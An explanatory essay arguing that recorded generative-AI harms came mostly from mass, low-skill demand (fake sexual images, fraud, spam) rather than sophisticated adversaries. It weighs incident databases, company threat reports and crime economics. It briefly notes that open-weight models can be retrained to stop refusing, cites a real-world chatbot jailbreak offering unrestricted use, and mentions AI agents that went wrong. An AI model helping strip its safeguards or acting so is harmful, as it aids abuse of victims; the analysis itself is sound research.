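# Why the harms of generative AI came more from mass demand than from sophisticated adversaries

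## What people feared and what happened

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Image generators draw on statistical relationships between pictures and written descriptions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described both this way in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). The phrase "generative AI" became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points out that people operate these systems in ordinary language, which opened them to users with no technical training.

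Warnings about harmful uses of generative AI began years before most of the public had the tools. Many described damage on a national scale, such as swung elections, break-ins at critical systems, and biological weapons. Much of the harm reported since then has come from large numbers of users with little skill, who used cheap tools to make sexual images of people without their consent, cheat strangers out of money, or produce spam. One explanation for the difference is mass demand, meaning that a very large number of ordinary people want something a tool can provide, including harmful things.

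Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do something that harms others, such as having a chatbot write letters from a fake bank. Unintended harm from accidents and model errors, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, is not misuse. An incident is a single reported event in which an AI system had a part in harm or near-harm. Because this includes accidents, a list of incidents will usually mix misuse with other things.

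### Hosted models and open-weight models

How much a developer can do about misuse depends heavily on how it offers the model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training produces. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, through a chatbot or an interface that lets other companies build products on the model, so all requests pass through the developer's systems. Altman told the senators that this let OpenAI monitor for misuse and act on it. The company's rules at the time banned malware, fraud, violent content and high-volume political campaigning, among other things. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for violations, and OpenAI then warned the user or took enforcement action. Altman also said that the arrangement protected OpenAI's intellectual property, so safety was only part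 of the motive.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. When someone runs one at home, the developer cannot see the requests, close an account or recall the copy. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the files can train it further until it stops refusing. Most of the dependable safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse) for open-weight models come from outside the model, from payment companies, social networks, the police and the websites that host altered versions. Many people use a website or app that somebody else has built on an open-weight model, and its operator can see their requests even though the developer cannot.

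### Skill, number and severity

People discussing AI misuse often fail to separate the skill of the offender, the number of offenders, and the damage each act does. A sophisticated adversary is a person or group with unusual skill, money or organisation, such as a state intelligence service or an expert criminal group. There are few of these, and their acts do not always cause grave harm. An intelligence service can run thousands of fake accounts that hardly anybody reads. Unskilled people can also cause serious harm, as when a teenager does lasting damage to a classmate with one fake photograph.

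A rough formula helps to keep the matters apart:

total harm = number of offenders × acts per offender × average severity of an act

Suppose that 200,000 people each make one fake sexual image, and that one criminal group shuts down one hospital's computers. The images outnumber the attack 200,000 to 1, but this doesn't settle which did more harm, because the count leaves out severity, and people will disagree about how to compare the two. Total harm depends on how many people commit an act, how often they commit it, and how severe it is. Skill matters because it limits these factors. If an act takes years of training, few people can commit it, and they cannot commit it often. A tool that removes the need for training mainly raises the number of offenders. For some acts it could also let untrained people do more severe harm, and the gravest warnings were about that possibility.

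People without technical skill can also rely on the skill of whoever built a tool. For example, a nudification tool turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Someone with technical ability had to build it, but the user needs only a photograph.

### The warnings

An early and much-discussed warning came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained the language model on text from 8 million web pages, but withheld it because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller version. It listed four malicious uses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

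None of the four requires a sophisticated adversary, and spam is a clear example of cheap, high-volume misuse. OpenAI's fears in 2019 therefore included misuse by people without expertise. It also worried about organised political actors, and wrote that the technology was cutting the cost of disinformation campaigns. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to gain time for a debate about publication.

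In May 2019 OpenAI released a medium-sized version of GPT-2 and shared the larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It also listed the considerations behind its release decisions, including ease of use, the likelihood that others would replicate the model, evidence of actual use, and the strength of demand for beneficial purposes. It did not list demand for harmful purposes separately, although evidence of actual use comes close. Later that year the company published the full model with its code and weights so that others could work on detecting its output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. By then, other developers had released larger models.

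After ChatGPT's release, the fear that drew the most public attention was about elections. *Senate Hearing 118-037* records Senator Josh Hawley asking Altman in May 2023 whether people should worry about language models that could help campaigns or foreign actors steer voters. Altman called it "one of my areas of greatest concern". He was thinking of one-to-one, interactive disinformation, and he pointed to the American election the following year. In written testimony a month later, he added that false content does significant harm only if somebody also distributes it, a qualification that became important in the later debate.

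In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, published *The Global Risks Report 2024*, which ranked risks in a list that commentators cited for the rest of the year. The report surveyed 1,490 experts from business, government, universities and civil society in September and October 2023. One question asked them to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Extreme weather came first, chosen by 66% of respondents, and AI-generated misinformation and disinformation came second, with 53%. Another question asked how severe each risk would be over two years, and there misinformation and disinformation came first. That category was not specific to AI, and it covered false information "deliberate or otherwise", so part of it was not misuse. The lead was also narrow, with misinformation and disinformation averaging 4.7 on a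 seven-point scale and war between states, in fifth place, averaging 4.2. This section uses the survey as a measure of what worried people in late 2023.

In its own commentary, the Forum expected a wide range of actors to cause trouble, since convincing fakes no longer required "a niche skill set". Most of the commentary covered contested elections, unrest and repression, at a time when close to three billion people were due to vote within two years. It briefly mentioned deepfake pornography made without consent, alongside stock-market manipulation, as an example of a new class of crime.

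Others used stronger language. Simon and Altay collect predictions from 2023 and 2024, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". *AI-pocalypse* (2024), an analysis by the organisers of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on security policy, notes that some observers had declared an "AI election year". It also notes that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had compared AI disinformation to an atomic bomb. In October 2024, it judged that the feared damage had not occurred.

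On 16 February 2024 Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and twelve other companies acted on the fear by signing a voluntary pact, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), committed them to detecting and labelling fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. It covered open models as well as the companies' own platforms. The signatories conceded that "cheapfakes", made with ordinary editing, could serve the same purposes. The content they promised to fight did not include fake nudes of private citizens.

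The companies that built the most capable systems, or frontier models, worried at least as much about weapons and hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that propaganda and misinformation were already risks. Within two or three years, he expected, AI systems might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, through cyberattacks, nuclear technology, chemistry and above all biology. He argued that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that no textbook or search engine supplies, which keeps most people from making one. He said existing models could supply some of the missing pieces, though unreliably, and if progress continued at the same pace, later models could supply all of them unless developers put protections in place.

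Amodei was worried about uplift, the specialists' term for how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. He said AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". This fear was also about people without expert training, but the harm would be more severe, and a very small number of offenders could cause it. He argued that testing should put national security risks first because they were close and severe, while tests "could also cover" misinformation, privacy and child safety.

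Other commitments of the period had a similar emphasis. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including outside testing against major risks "such as to biosecurity and cybersecurity", according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. The testing was also to cover misuse and societal risks more generally, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Days later Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described a turn towards national security in red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team, whose subjects in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* are individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical, biological,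 radiological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help, but not fraud or sexual images.

The companies also tried to limit common misuse. Altman's testimony describes a ban on adult content and a system that checked uploads to OpenAI's image tools for known child abuse material. In rough terms, everyday moderation handled what users were already doing, while forward-looking research focused on catastrophe.

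OpenAI, the World Economic Forum and Amodei were all right about one major thing, that AI would give people abilities they had lacked. But they reasoned mostly from what the tools would make possible, and said much less about what a few hundred million new users would want to do with them.

### Three claims

The argument from mass demand includes a factual claim, a causal claim and a policy claim, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

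Hacking operations by criminals and states, which investigators documented in 2025 and 2026, complicate the claim that most of the recorded harm from misuse came from people with little skill. Some of the people behind these operations were sophisticated adversaries by any definition, and they used AI systems for part of the work. Others are hard to classify, because a criminal who could never have broken into a company without an AI system has little skill but gets an expert's result. Incident records also probably miss more of what skilled offenders do, since spies try to leave no trace, whereas fraud victims often discover that their money is gone.

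One explanation for this pattern is that cheap tools met latent demand, the economists' term for demand that already existed but was held back by cost, effort or lack of skill. If so, harm should have grown most where one of those three was the main constraint, and little where the constraint was something else, such as reaching an audience or obtaining dangerous materials. There are two serious rival explanations. The models of 2023 and 2024 may have been better at pictures and prose than at hacking or biology, in which case the pattern would shift as models improved. Or the early worry about weapons may have led to safeguards that worked, in which case the scarcity of such harm wouldn't show that the worry was misplaced.

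The policy claim, that safeguards should put more effort into the common harms, does not follow from the other two claims. Even if nearly every recorded offender were unskilled and nearly every act did far less harm than an epidemic, one successful biological attack could do more harm than all the recorded acts combined, and its absence from a short record is weak evidence that it is unlikely. The policy claim also depends on whose models people misuse. If most makers of fake sexual images use open-weight models, a frontier developer that moves staff from biosecurity to image abuse will prevent little abuse beyond its own service.

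## What incident records count and what they miss

The claim that most recorded harm from misuse came from people with little skill relies on lists of incidents. The three public collections that researchers cite most often are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. Each is compiled differently, and none is a sample that could be used to estimate how common a kind of harm is.

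### How an event becomes a record

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet. He recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he wanted AI developers to have a shared record of failures like aviation's, which keeps companies from repeating each other's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors review it, then people and software classify it. According to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), McGregor's slides for a US government workshop, the database held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Those reports covered about 1,500 incidents, because editors file reports of the same event under one number.

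Each incident adds one to the total, though incidents vary enormously in size. One is a fake nude of a single classmate that a student in Texas reportedly posted on Snapchat. Another is the case of a New Jersey man accused of publishing hundreds of albums of fake pornography, and a third is a network of investment scams spread over 15,500 web domains.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes its repository as an independent public-interest initiative. The repository covers controversies as well as incidents, and ordinary algorithms as well as generative AI. People submit and review its entries by hand. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), its compilers define an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or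 crisis. Researchers use the repository as data. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, uses its privacy and ethics cases to build a classification of incidents and the circumstances that contribute to them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes statistics and policy advice, runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor almost entirely by software, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 events a day touch on AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then read the individual articles and change an event's label if most of its articles point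 to a different one. Another model writes the title, summary and severity rating, and merges entries that describe the same thing. The software adds articles to an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event, so a scandal that runs for months can produce several entries.

The public total on the OECD's monitor combines incidents, which have caused harm, with hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Some entries have nothing to do with misuse. On 1 December 2026, the newest entry on the monitor's page concerned a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse. At the end of June, it concerned Finland's plan to use AI throughout its public sector, which had raised fears about jobs.

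### What the rising totals mean

Incident counts are rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the database's editors added 108 new incident IDs between November 2025 and January 2026. They added 109 in the next three months and 148 between May and July. By September, the IDs had reached 1697.

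The jump from 109 to 148 doesn't show that harm rose by a third in a quarter, because the count depends partly on where the database's editor looks. In the roundup for May to July 2026, the editor, Daniel Atherton, explains that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press for earlier cases that nobody outside the country had noticed. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 entries in his group for political influence operations concern Kosovo. Without them, the group would have 11 entries, fewer than the 12 for sexual images, so his search changed the ranking. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as a measure of frequency.

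The editors also keep adding old events. In September 2026 they entered the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, based on a news story from October 2022. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the figures for past years keep changing for the same reason.

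The OECD's numbers are larger. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article on the Stanford survey, gives 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and a sustained monthly average above 300. An earlier version of the OECD monitor's page, whose newest entry was from 29 June 2026, showed a total of about 16,133. By the start of December the total was about 19,533, an increase of 3,400 in about 155 days, or 22 a day. The OECD's methodology page gives two daily figures, around 10 and around 30. Some of the growth may be older events, since OECD staff were still reworking those from before November 2024. The monitor's total is more than eleven times the highest number in the AI Incident Database, and the obvious explanation is that the monitor collects incidents more broadly.

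The number of incidents can also rise while the risk falls. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are getting safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road, so the question is whether the technology is getting safer "on a 'miles traveled' basis". Nobody has an equivalent of miles for misuse. The OECD instead uses the volume of news about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation from the OECD's team, reports that incidents are rising in number but stable as a share of all AI events in the news, while according to the monitor's own page the share has fallen. This is weak evidence about harm per use, because news about AI also grows when companies raise money or governments pass laws, but it does suggest that much of the rise in the raw count reflects growing attention to AI.

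### Two studies that sorted the cases

These totals mix misuse with robotaxi crashes and invented citations in legal briefs, so somebody has to read and sort the entries to learn anything about misuse. Two groups have done this for generative AI on a useful scale.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, covers 191 cases reported from January 2023 to March 2024. The researchers found the reports with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with keyword searches of the press, then removed duplicates and irrelevant items. They excluded accidents and model errors but included attacks on AI systems. Two of them read each report and noted the tactics, meaning what the offender did with or to the AI tool, and the goal where the report allowed an educated guess.

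In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the tools' ordinary functions, such as copying a voice, making a picture or writing posts in bulk. The rest involved attacks on the models, and nearly all of those were researchers' demonstrations. Only two of the recorded attacks happened in the real world. One was by artists who wanted to stop companies from training on their work, and the other gave users a chatbot without restrictions.

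This supports the idea that most misuse relied on cheap, easy-to-use tools, but it describes the technique and doesn't establish who the offenders were. An intelligence service that makes a fake photograph with a public image generator is still a sophisticated adversary, even though it is using an ordinary capability. Marchal and colleagues do say that most of the cases required minimal technical expertise, but the offenders may have had more skill than they needed.

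The goals behind the incidents fit the mass-demand argument less well. Opinion manipulation was the most common, at 27%, ahead of profit at 21% and fraud at 18%. Marchal and colleagues describe these as shares of reported cases, but the percentages come from a table of 249 tactics, and one case could involve several. A political campaign that uses fake personas, fabricated news pictures and mass posting adds three to opinion manipulation, while a pupil who makes one fake nude of a classmate adds one to harassment. The method therefore gives extra weight to elaborate operations, and the percentages don't show how many of the 191 cases were political.

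Still, political manipulation was a large part of what the press found, so the result isn't simply that people feared election interference and got fraud and pornography instead. The cases involve state-sponsored groups, but also party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, consultants who invented flattering news stories for a Philadelphia sheriff, and the campaign team of an Argentine presidential candidate. Much of this was a kind of misuse people had feared, carried out by ordinary political workers. The coding also records what people tried to do, so a fake video that nobody believed counts as much as one that fooled many people.

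The list of goals obscures how often sexual images appeared. Of the 249 tactics coded, 31 (12%) involved sexual images, 22 of adults without their consent and 9 of children. But 13 of the 31 are listed under profit, because somebody was selling the images or the service, and 12 are listed under harassment. A reader who looked only at the goals would find 6% for harassment and 1% for child abuse and might think such images were rare.

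Li and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers coded each incident for the type of output, who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. They settled disagreements by discussion.

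They coded 198 incidents, about 40%, as malicious use, which they defined as a bad actor using generative AI to help harm others. That is close to what misuse means here. The remaining incidents included systems that stated falsehoods (56), developers who collected data without consent (86), and people who used AI where others expected human work (80). An incident could fall into more than one category. Malicious use was the most common failure for images, video, audio and systems with mixed output, while false statements were prominent for text.

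Most of the harm fell on people and organizations that had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake video or a magazine flooded with machine-written stories. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, the great majority of which harmed the person using the system. The difference matters for safeguards because a user who gets a convincing fake nude, unlike one who gets a wrong answer, has no reason to complain. The person depicted does, but isn't the customer and may never learn which company made the tool.

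The table lists some of the numbers alongside the latest groups from the AI Incident Database. The units differ, so only the rough order within each column is informative.

| Kind of harm | Marchal and colleagues, 249 tactics, 2023–24 | Li and colleagues, 499 incidents | Atherton, 148 new entries, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation | 66 (27%) | 95 (19%) | 25 (17%) |
| Fraud or financial loss | 45 (18%) | 52 (10%) | 27 (18%) |
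| Sexual images | 31 (12%) | 46 (9%) | 12 (8%) |
| Cyberattacks | 3 (1%) | 11 (2%) | 11 (7%), including agents that went wrong by accident |

Political manipulation was the most common goal in Marchal and colleagues' cases. In Li and colleagues' coding it came second among single harms, behind impersonation and identity theft (108 incidents), which the table leaves out because they can serve fraud as well as politics. Li and colleagues' coding rules probably raised the political figure. When they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they coded an imagined worst case. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the number of people affected. Both rules favour harms to whole societies. A fake clip of a candidate can count as political manipulation even if its effect is unknown, while the harm to the candidate's own reputation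 may go unrecorded.

### Newer codings and their definitions

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database to sort the ways harm comes about into six categories, three intentional and three unintentional. Hoffmann then checked the categories against a random sample of 200 incidents. She defines misuse more narrowly than usual, as using a system for harm against its developer's intentions. Software built for a harmful purpose goes under "harm by design" instead. That category includes nudification apps, some weapons, and shopping sites whose operators allegedly rigged search results to favour their own brands.

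Hoffmann's reason is practical, since a developer may be able to help when only the user wants the harm, but a government has to stop a developer who wants it. However, her figures for misuse aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, and the difference mainly affects one of the most common harms. Hoffmann also admits that the line is hard to draw in practice, because outsiders often can't tell whether an app uses an existing model or one made specially for it.

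She concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to how capable the model is. Many of her examples involve simple, single-purpose systems. That fits the argument from mass demand, although she reviewed only incidents that the press had noticed.

Severity is the least reliable part of incident coding. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project in which language models rate reports from the AI Incident Database, including how serious each of ten types of harm was. To check the method, the researchers had two experts independently read reports of the same ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on placing incidents in the risk categories of European law. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint answer at least as well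 as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is not a demanding standard. A sample larger than ten incidents might give different figures. For now, though, any estimate that multiplies the number of incidents by their average severity relies on ratings that even careful readers disagree about.

### What never reaches the records

A record exists only if somebody notices an act, somebody reports it, and an editor or a program picks up the report. As a rough formula:

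records = number of acts × chance that an act becomes a record

Suppose people commit 10,000 acts of a common, minor kind and 100 of a rare, dramatic kind. If 0.1% of the common acts and half of the rare ones become records, there will be 10 records of the common kind and 50 of the rare. The common act happens 100 times as often, but a researcher who counts records will find the rare one five times as often. The relative frequency is therefore off by a factor of 500, which is the ratio between the two reporting rates, 50% and 0.1%. Reading the records more carefully wouldn't help, because the error comes from which acts get recorded.

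The same arithmetic can hide the rare act. If the 100 rare acts are break-ins by a spy agency and only 1% come to light, they leave one record, compared with 10 for the common act. Reporting bias can go in either direction, so assuming that the press exaggerates dramatic events doesn't correct for it.

Different kinds of misuse are probably reported at very different rates. Li and colleagues expect incidents that are sensational or easy to understand, such as deepfake impersonations, to be over-reported. Hoffmann makes a similar point and adds that recent public debate has been about deliberate misuse. Fake videos of presidents get noticed because presidents are famous. A woman whose former neighbour makes a fake nude of her may not know it exists, and if she does, she has good reasons not to tell a newspaper. Fraud falls somewhere in between, because victims learn of the loss but may not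 learn that the caller's voice was artificial.

Incident records most clearly miss covert operations. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed hidden operations and tactics that were new or hard to detect. Their count of three tactics aimed at cyberattacks, out of 249, is therefore almost no evidence of how many hackers were using AI. People who know about incidents are often unwilling to disclose them. In his *Notes*, McGregor explains that a company that keeps a written record of harm its product did may have to give it to people suing the company. He had hoped that companies and governments would pool their incidents, but after eight years they had not. Laws in Europe and California require some reporting, but only for the most serious cases.

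Common harms can also stop being news. A local paper may cover the first case of fake nudes at a school in its area, and perhaps the second, but not the tenth. If the 10,000 acts double to 20,000 while the chance that each is recorded falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, the number of records drops from 10 to 8 and the problem appears to shrink. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A declining share could mean that the harm became less common, that editors lost interest, or that another theme grew faster, and the coverage alone can't show which.

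McGregor's slides describe the difficulty with the volume of misuse more bluntly: "We are approaching an infinity." A general-purpose system can help with almost any harmful act, and past a certain point listing each case makes little more sense than listing every fraud that involved a telephone.

Incident records miss slow harms. Both the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, but a gradual change has no date on which it happened. Li and colleagues give the example of magazines that received so many machine-written submissions that their editors closed the online forms. The closure gets a record, but the months of extra reading that led up to it do not, and neither do magazines whose editors put up with the extra work. Spam also goes unrecorded, because each message takes only a few seconds of its reader's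 time, which is too little for a journalist to write about.

Language also biases the records. Before Atherton's search, they lacked much of what had happened in Kosovo because few people outside the country had reported it. There is no reason to think Kosovo is unusual among small countries, except that someone searched for its incidents.

The collections are still good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, and of how people carry it out and whom it hurts. Each count is a rough minimum. But the collections can't show what share of all misuse involves a given type of harm or offender. Estimating that share requires a source with a known population, such as a survey of a random sample of pupils or a bank's log of all its disputed payments.

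### Why companies' threat reports lean the other way

Developers of hosted models can see users' requests, so they can find operations whose victims suspect nothing. Several publish reports on what they find, and these give a very different picture of misuse from incident records.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). The offenders include suspected state groups, sellers of commercial spyware, and professional criminals. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

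Selecting cases for novelty favours skilled and unusual misuse. If a thousand people ask a chatbot for a begging letter from an invented charity, the thousandth request is neither notable nor novel, and automated systems or routine moderation will handle it, if it is handled at all. An espionage group that has its malware rewritten whenever security software detects it is the kind of case such a report is meant to cover. Anthropic also wants the report to help other developers and governments recognise the same patterns, and they have little use for another example of something they see every day. There may be a commercial motive as well, since catching spies makes a company look vigilant and important, although that wouldn't make the cases untrue.

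Companies also see only the misuse of their own models. Sexual images made without consent are not among Anthropic's seven areas, but that is not evidence that they are rare. Li and colleagues found that every nudification tool they could identify ran on an openly available model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, so the model's developer could not see the misuse.

Anthropic's investigators no longer treat the sophistication of an operation as a reliable sign of who is behind it, because a lone operator with an AI system can now run the kind of campaign that used to require a skilled team. This makes it harder to count offenders by skill. Someone classifying incidents might read a news report about an elaborate break-in, wrongly infer an expert criminal group, and record a sophisticated adversary who never existed. They might also attribute a state agency's crude method to amateurs.

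Journalists' and companies' lists of incidents can complement each other, since journalists tend to find victims who are willing to talk and companies tend to find users whose activity stands out. Neither list would include a competent fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home, takes modest sums from many people and never lets them know that a machine wrote the messages. Nobody knows how many such fraudsters there are.

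## The economics of crime when a tool becomes cheap and easy

Incident records can't show how many people misuse AI, but economics can help us reason about how that number should change when a harmful act becomes easier. We start with one person deciding whether to commit an offence.

### When an offence pays

The usual economic model of crime comes from Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

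Four quantities matter. The gain, g, is whatever the person gets out of the act. Becker counted income "monetary plus psychic", so g can include revenge, sexual gratification or a laugh as well as cash. The effort, c, is the time, money and trouble the act takes. Becker didn't give effort its own symbol, but separating it makes it easier to see what a new tool changes. The chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is f, measured as the loss of money that would hurt as much.

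An offender whom a court convicts ends up with g − c − f. One who gets away with it ends up with g − c. Weighting each result by its probability gives the average:

p(g − c − f) + (1 − p)(g − c) = g − c − pf

Someone indifferent to risk cares only about this average, so for that person the act pays when

g > c + pf

Suppose a fake invoice would bring in $150, takes $100 worth of work, and carries a 1% chance of a punishment as bad as losing $10,000. The expected cost is 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = $200, which is more than the invoice would bring in. If a chatbot cuts the work to $10, the expected cost falls to $110, and the same person can now expect to gain $40, even though their morals and fear of the police haven't changed.

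For a person indifferent to risk, only the chance of punishment multiplied by its size matters, so a 1% chance of losing $10,000 deters as much as a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Rare, heavy punishment deters people more if they dislike risk and less if they enjoy it. Becker cites two early analyses of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, at least within the range of punishments studied. If the same is true of people who misuse AI, a higher chance of being traced will deter them more than longer sentences.

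### Targets and guardians

Becker's model describes the person making the choice but little of the situation. In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson filled part of that gap with what criminologists now call routine activity theory. They wanted to explain why burglary and robbery had risen in the United States after the Second World War although incomes and schooling had improved. They argued that such crimes need a motivated offender, a suitable target, and the absence of a capable guardian in the same place at the same time. A guardian can be a neighbour or a householder as well as a police officer. After the war more people spent the day away from home, and they owned more valuable, portable goods, so crime could rise even if nobody became more inclined to steal.

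The theory needs some adjustment for crimes committed through a computer, because the offender and the target no longer have to meet. Its three elements still help identify what generative AI changes. An image generator turns anyone whose photograph is online into a suitable target for a fake, and it gives people who already had the motive a means they lacked. The operator of a hosted model can act as a guardian, but nobody fills that role when a person runs an open-weight model at home.

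### Counting the offenders

Becker's condition applies to one person. To get a total, it has to apply to everyone who might want to commit the act:

number of acts = people with a motive × share of them for whom the act pays × acts per person

A cheaper tool can greatly raise the second factor without affecting the first. The size of the increase depends on how people's gains compare with the old and new costs. In the invented example below, the gains in each group are spread evenly over a range, and the cost includes the expected punishment.

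| | People with a motive | Range of gains | Fall in cost | Offenders before | Offenders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 1,000,000 | $0 to $20 | $50 to $1 | 0 | 950,000 |
| Experts | 1,000 | $0 to $1,000,000 | $10,000 to $5,000 | 990 | 995 |

No ordinary person gains more than $20, so at a cost of $50 nobody commits the act. At a cost of $1, it is profitable for everyone whose gain is above $1, which is 950,000 of the million people. It was already profitable for the 99% of experts whose gain was above $10,000, so halving their cost to $5,000 adds only the five whose gain is between those two amounts. The number of new offenders is the number of people whose gain lies between the new cost and the old one, so the $49 saving for ordinary people adds far more offenders than the $5,000 saving for experts.

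By the same rule, a tool can improve for years with no visible effect. If the cost to ordinary people had fallen from $50 to $25, nobody would have joined in, but at $15, 250,000 would have.

Punishment reduces the number of offenders by raising the expected cost of the crime. Suppose a conviction is as bad as losing $5,000 and one offender in a thousand is convicted. This raises the cost from $1 to $6 and reduces the number of offenders to 700,000. But keeping the chance of conviction, p, at one in a thousand takes 700 convictions. Becker uses the number of convictions, which is p times the number of offences, as a rough measure of what police and courts produce. If they can manage only a fixed number, p falls as offences rise. With 70 convictions instead of 700, the expected punishment would be about 38 cents, and it would deter only about 19,000 people. A large number of offenders can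 therefore weaken deterrence, which is less likely with a crime that has a thousand possible offenders.

The example holds acts per person constant, but a cheaper tool probably helps experts most by letting them commit more acts, because someone who finishes each job in half the time can take on more jobs. The 990 experts who were already active gain about $500 million in total, while the 950,000 newcomers gain about $10 million. If those experts committed 2% more acts, their extra gains would match those of all the newcomers. But an offender's gain is a poor measure of a victim's harm, and weighing acts by severity is a separate problem.

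### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asks why most internet users ignore most security advice and come to no regular harm, although almost all of them could be attacked successfully. Part of his explanation is that there aren't enough attackers. Even if two million people had attacked the two billion users of the time, users would have outnumbered them 1,000 to 1. The rest is that an attacker who wants money has to earn more on average than he spends, counting failed attempts, the search for victims and the work of turning a successful attack into cash.

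Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, a scalable attack is one for which

C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N)

Sending a phishing email to two million people costs hardly more than sending it to one million. With a targeted attack, such as a letter based on research into one person, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims because each one takes separate work. Herley calls these attacks non-scalable. Scalable attacks, such as mass phishing, reach enormous numbers of people, but millions of recipients can also report them, and their visibility attracts defenders and rival criminals. Only a minority of possible kinds of attack are scalable, since any step that needs a human being for each victim rules a technique out.

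Targeted attacks run into the difficulty of choosing whom to attack. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a certain trick and have money the attacker could actually collect, and that he needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. Herley shows that the attacker must then find some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among these people as among everyone else. For comparison, a mammogram gives a positive result about 14 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't, and doctors have had decades and millions of cases to improve it. (Herley has explained the implausible stories in Nigerian scam emails by the same need to find the few people worth pursuing.)

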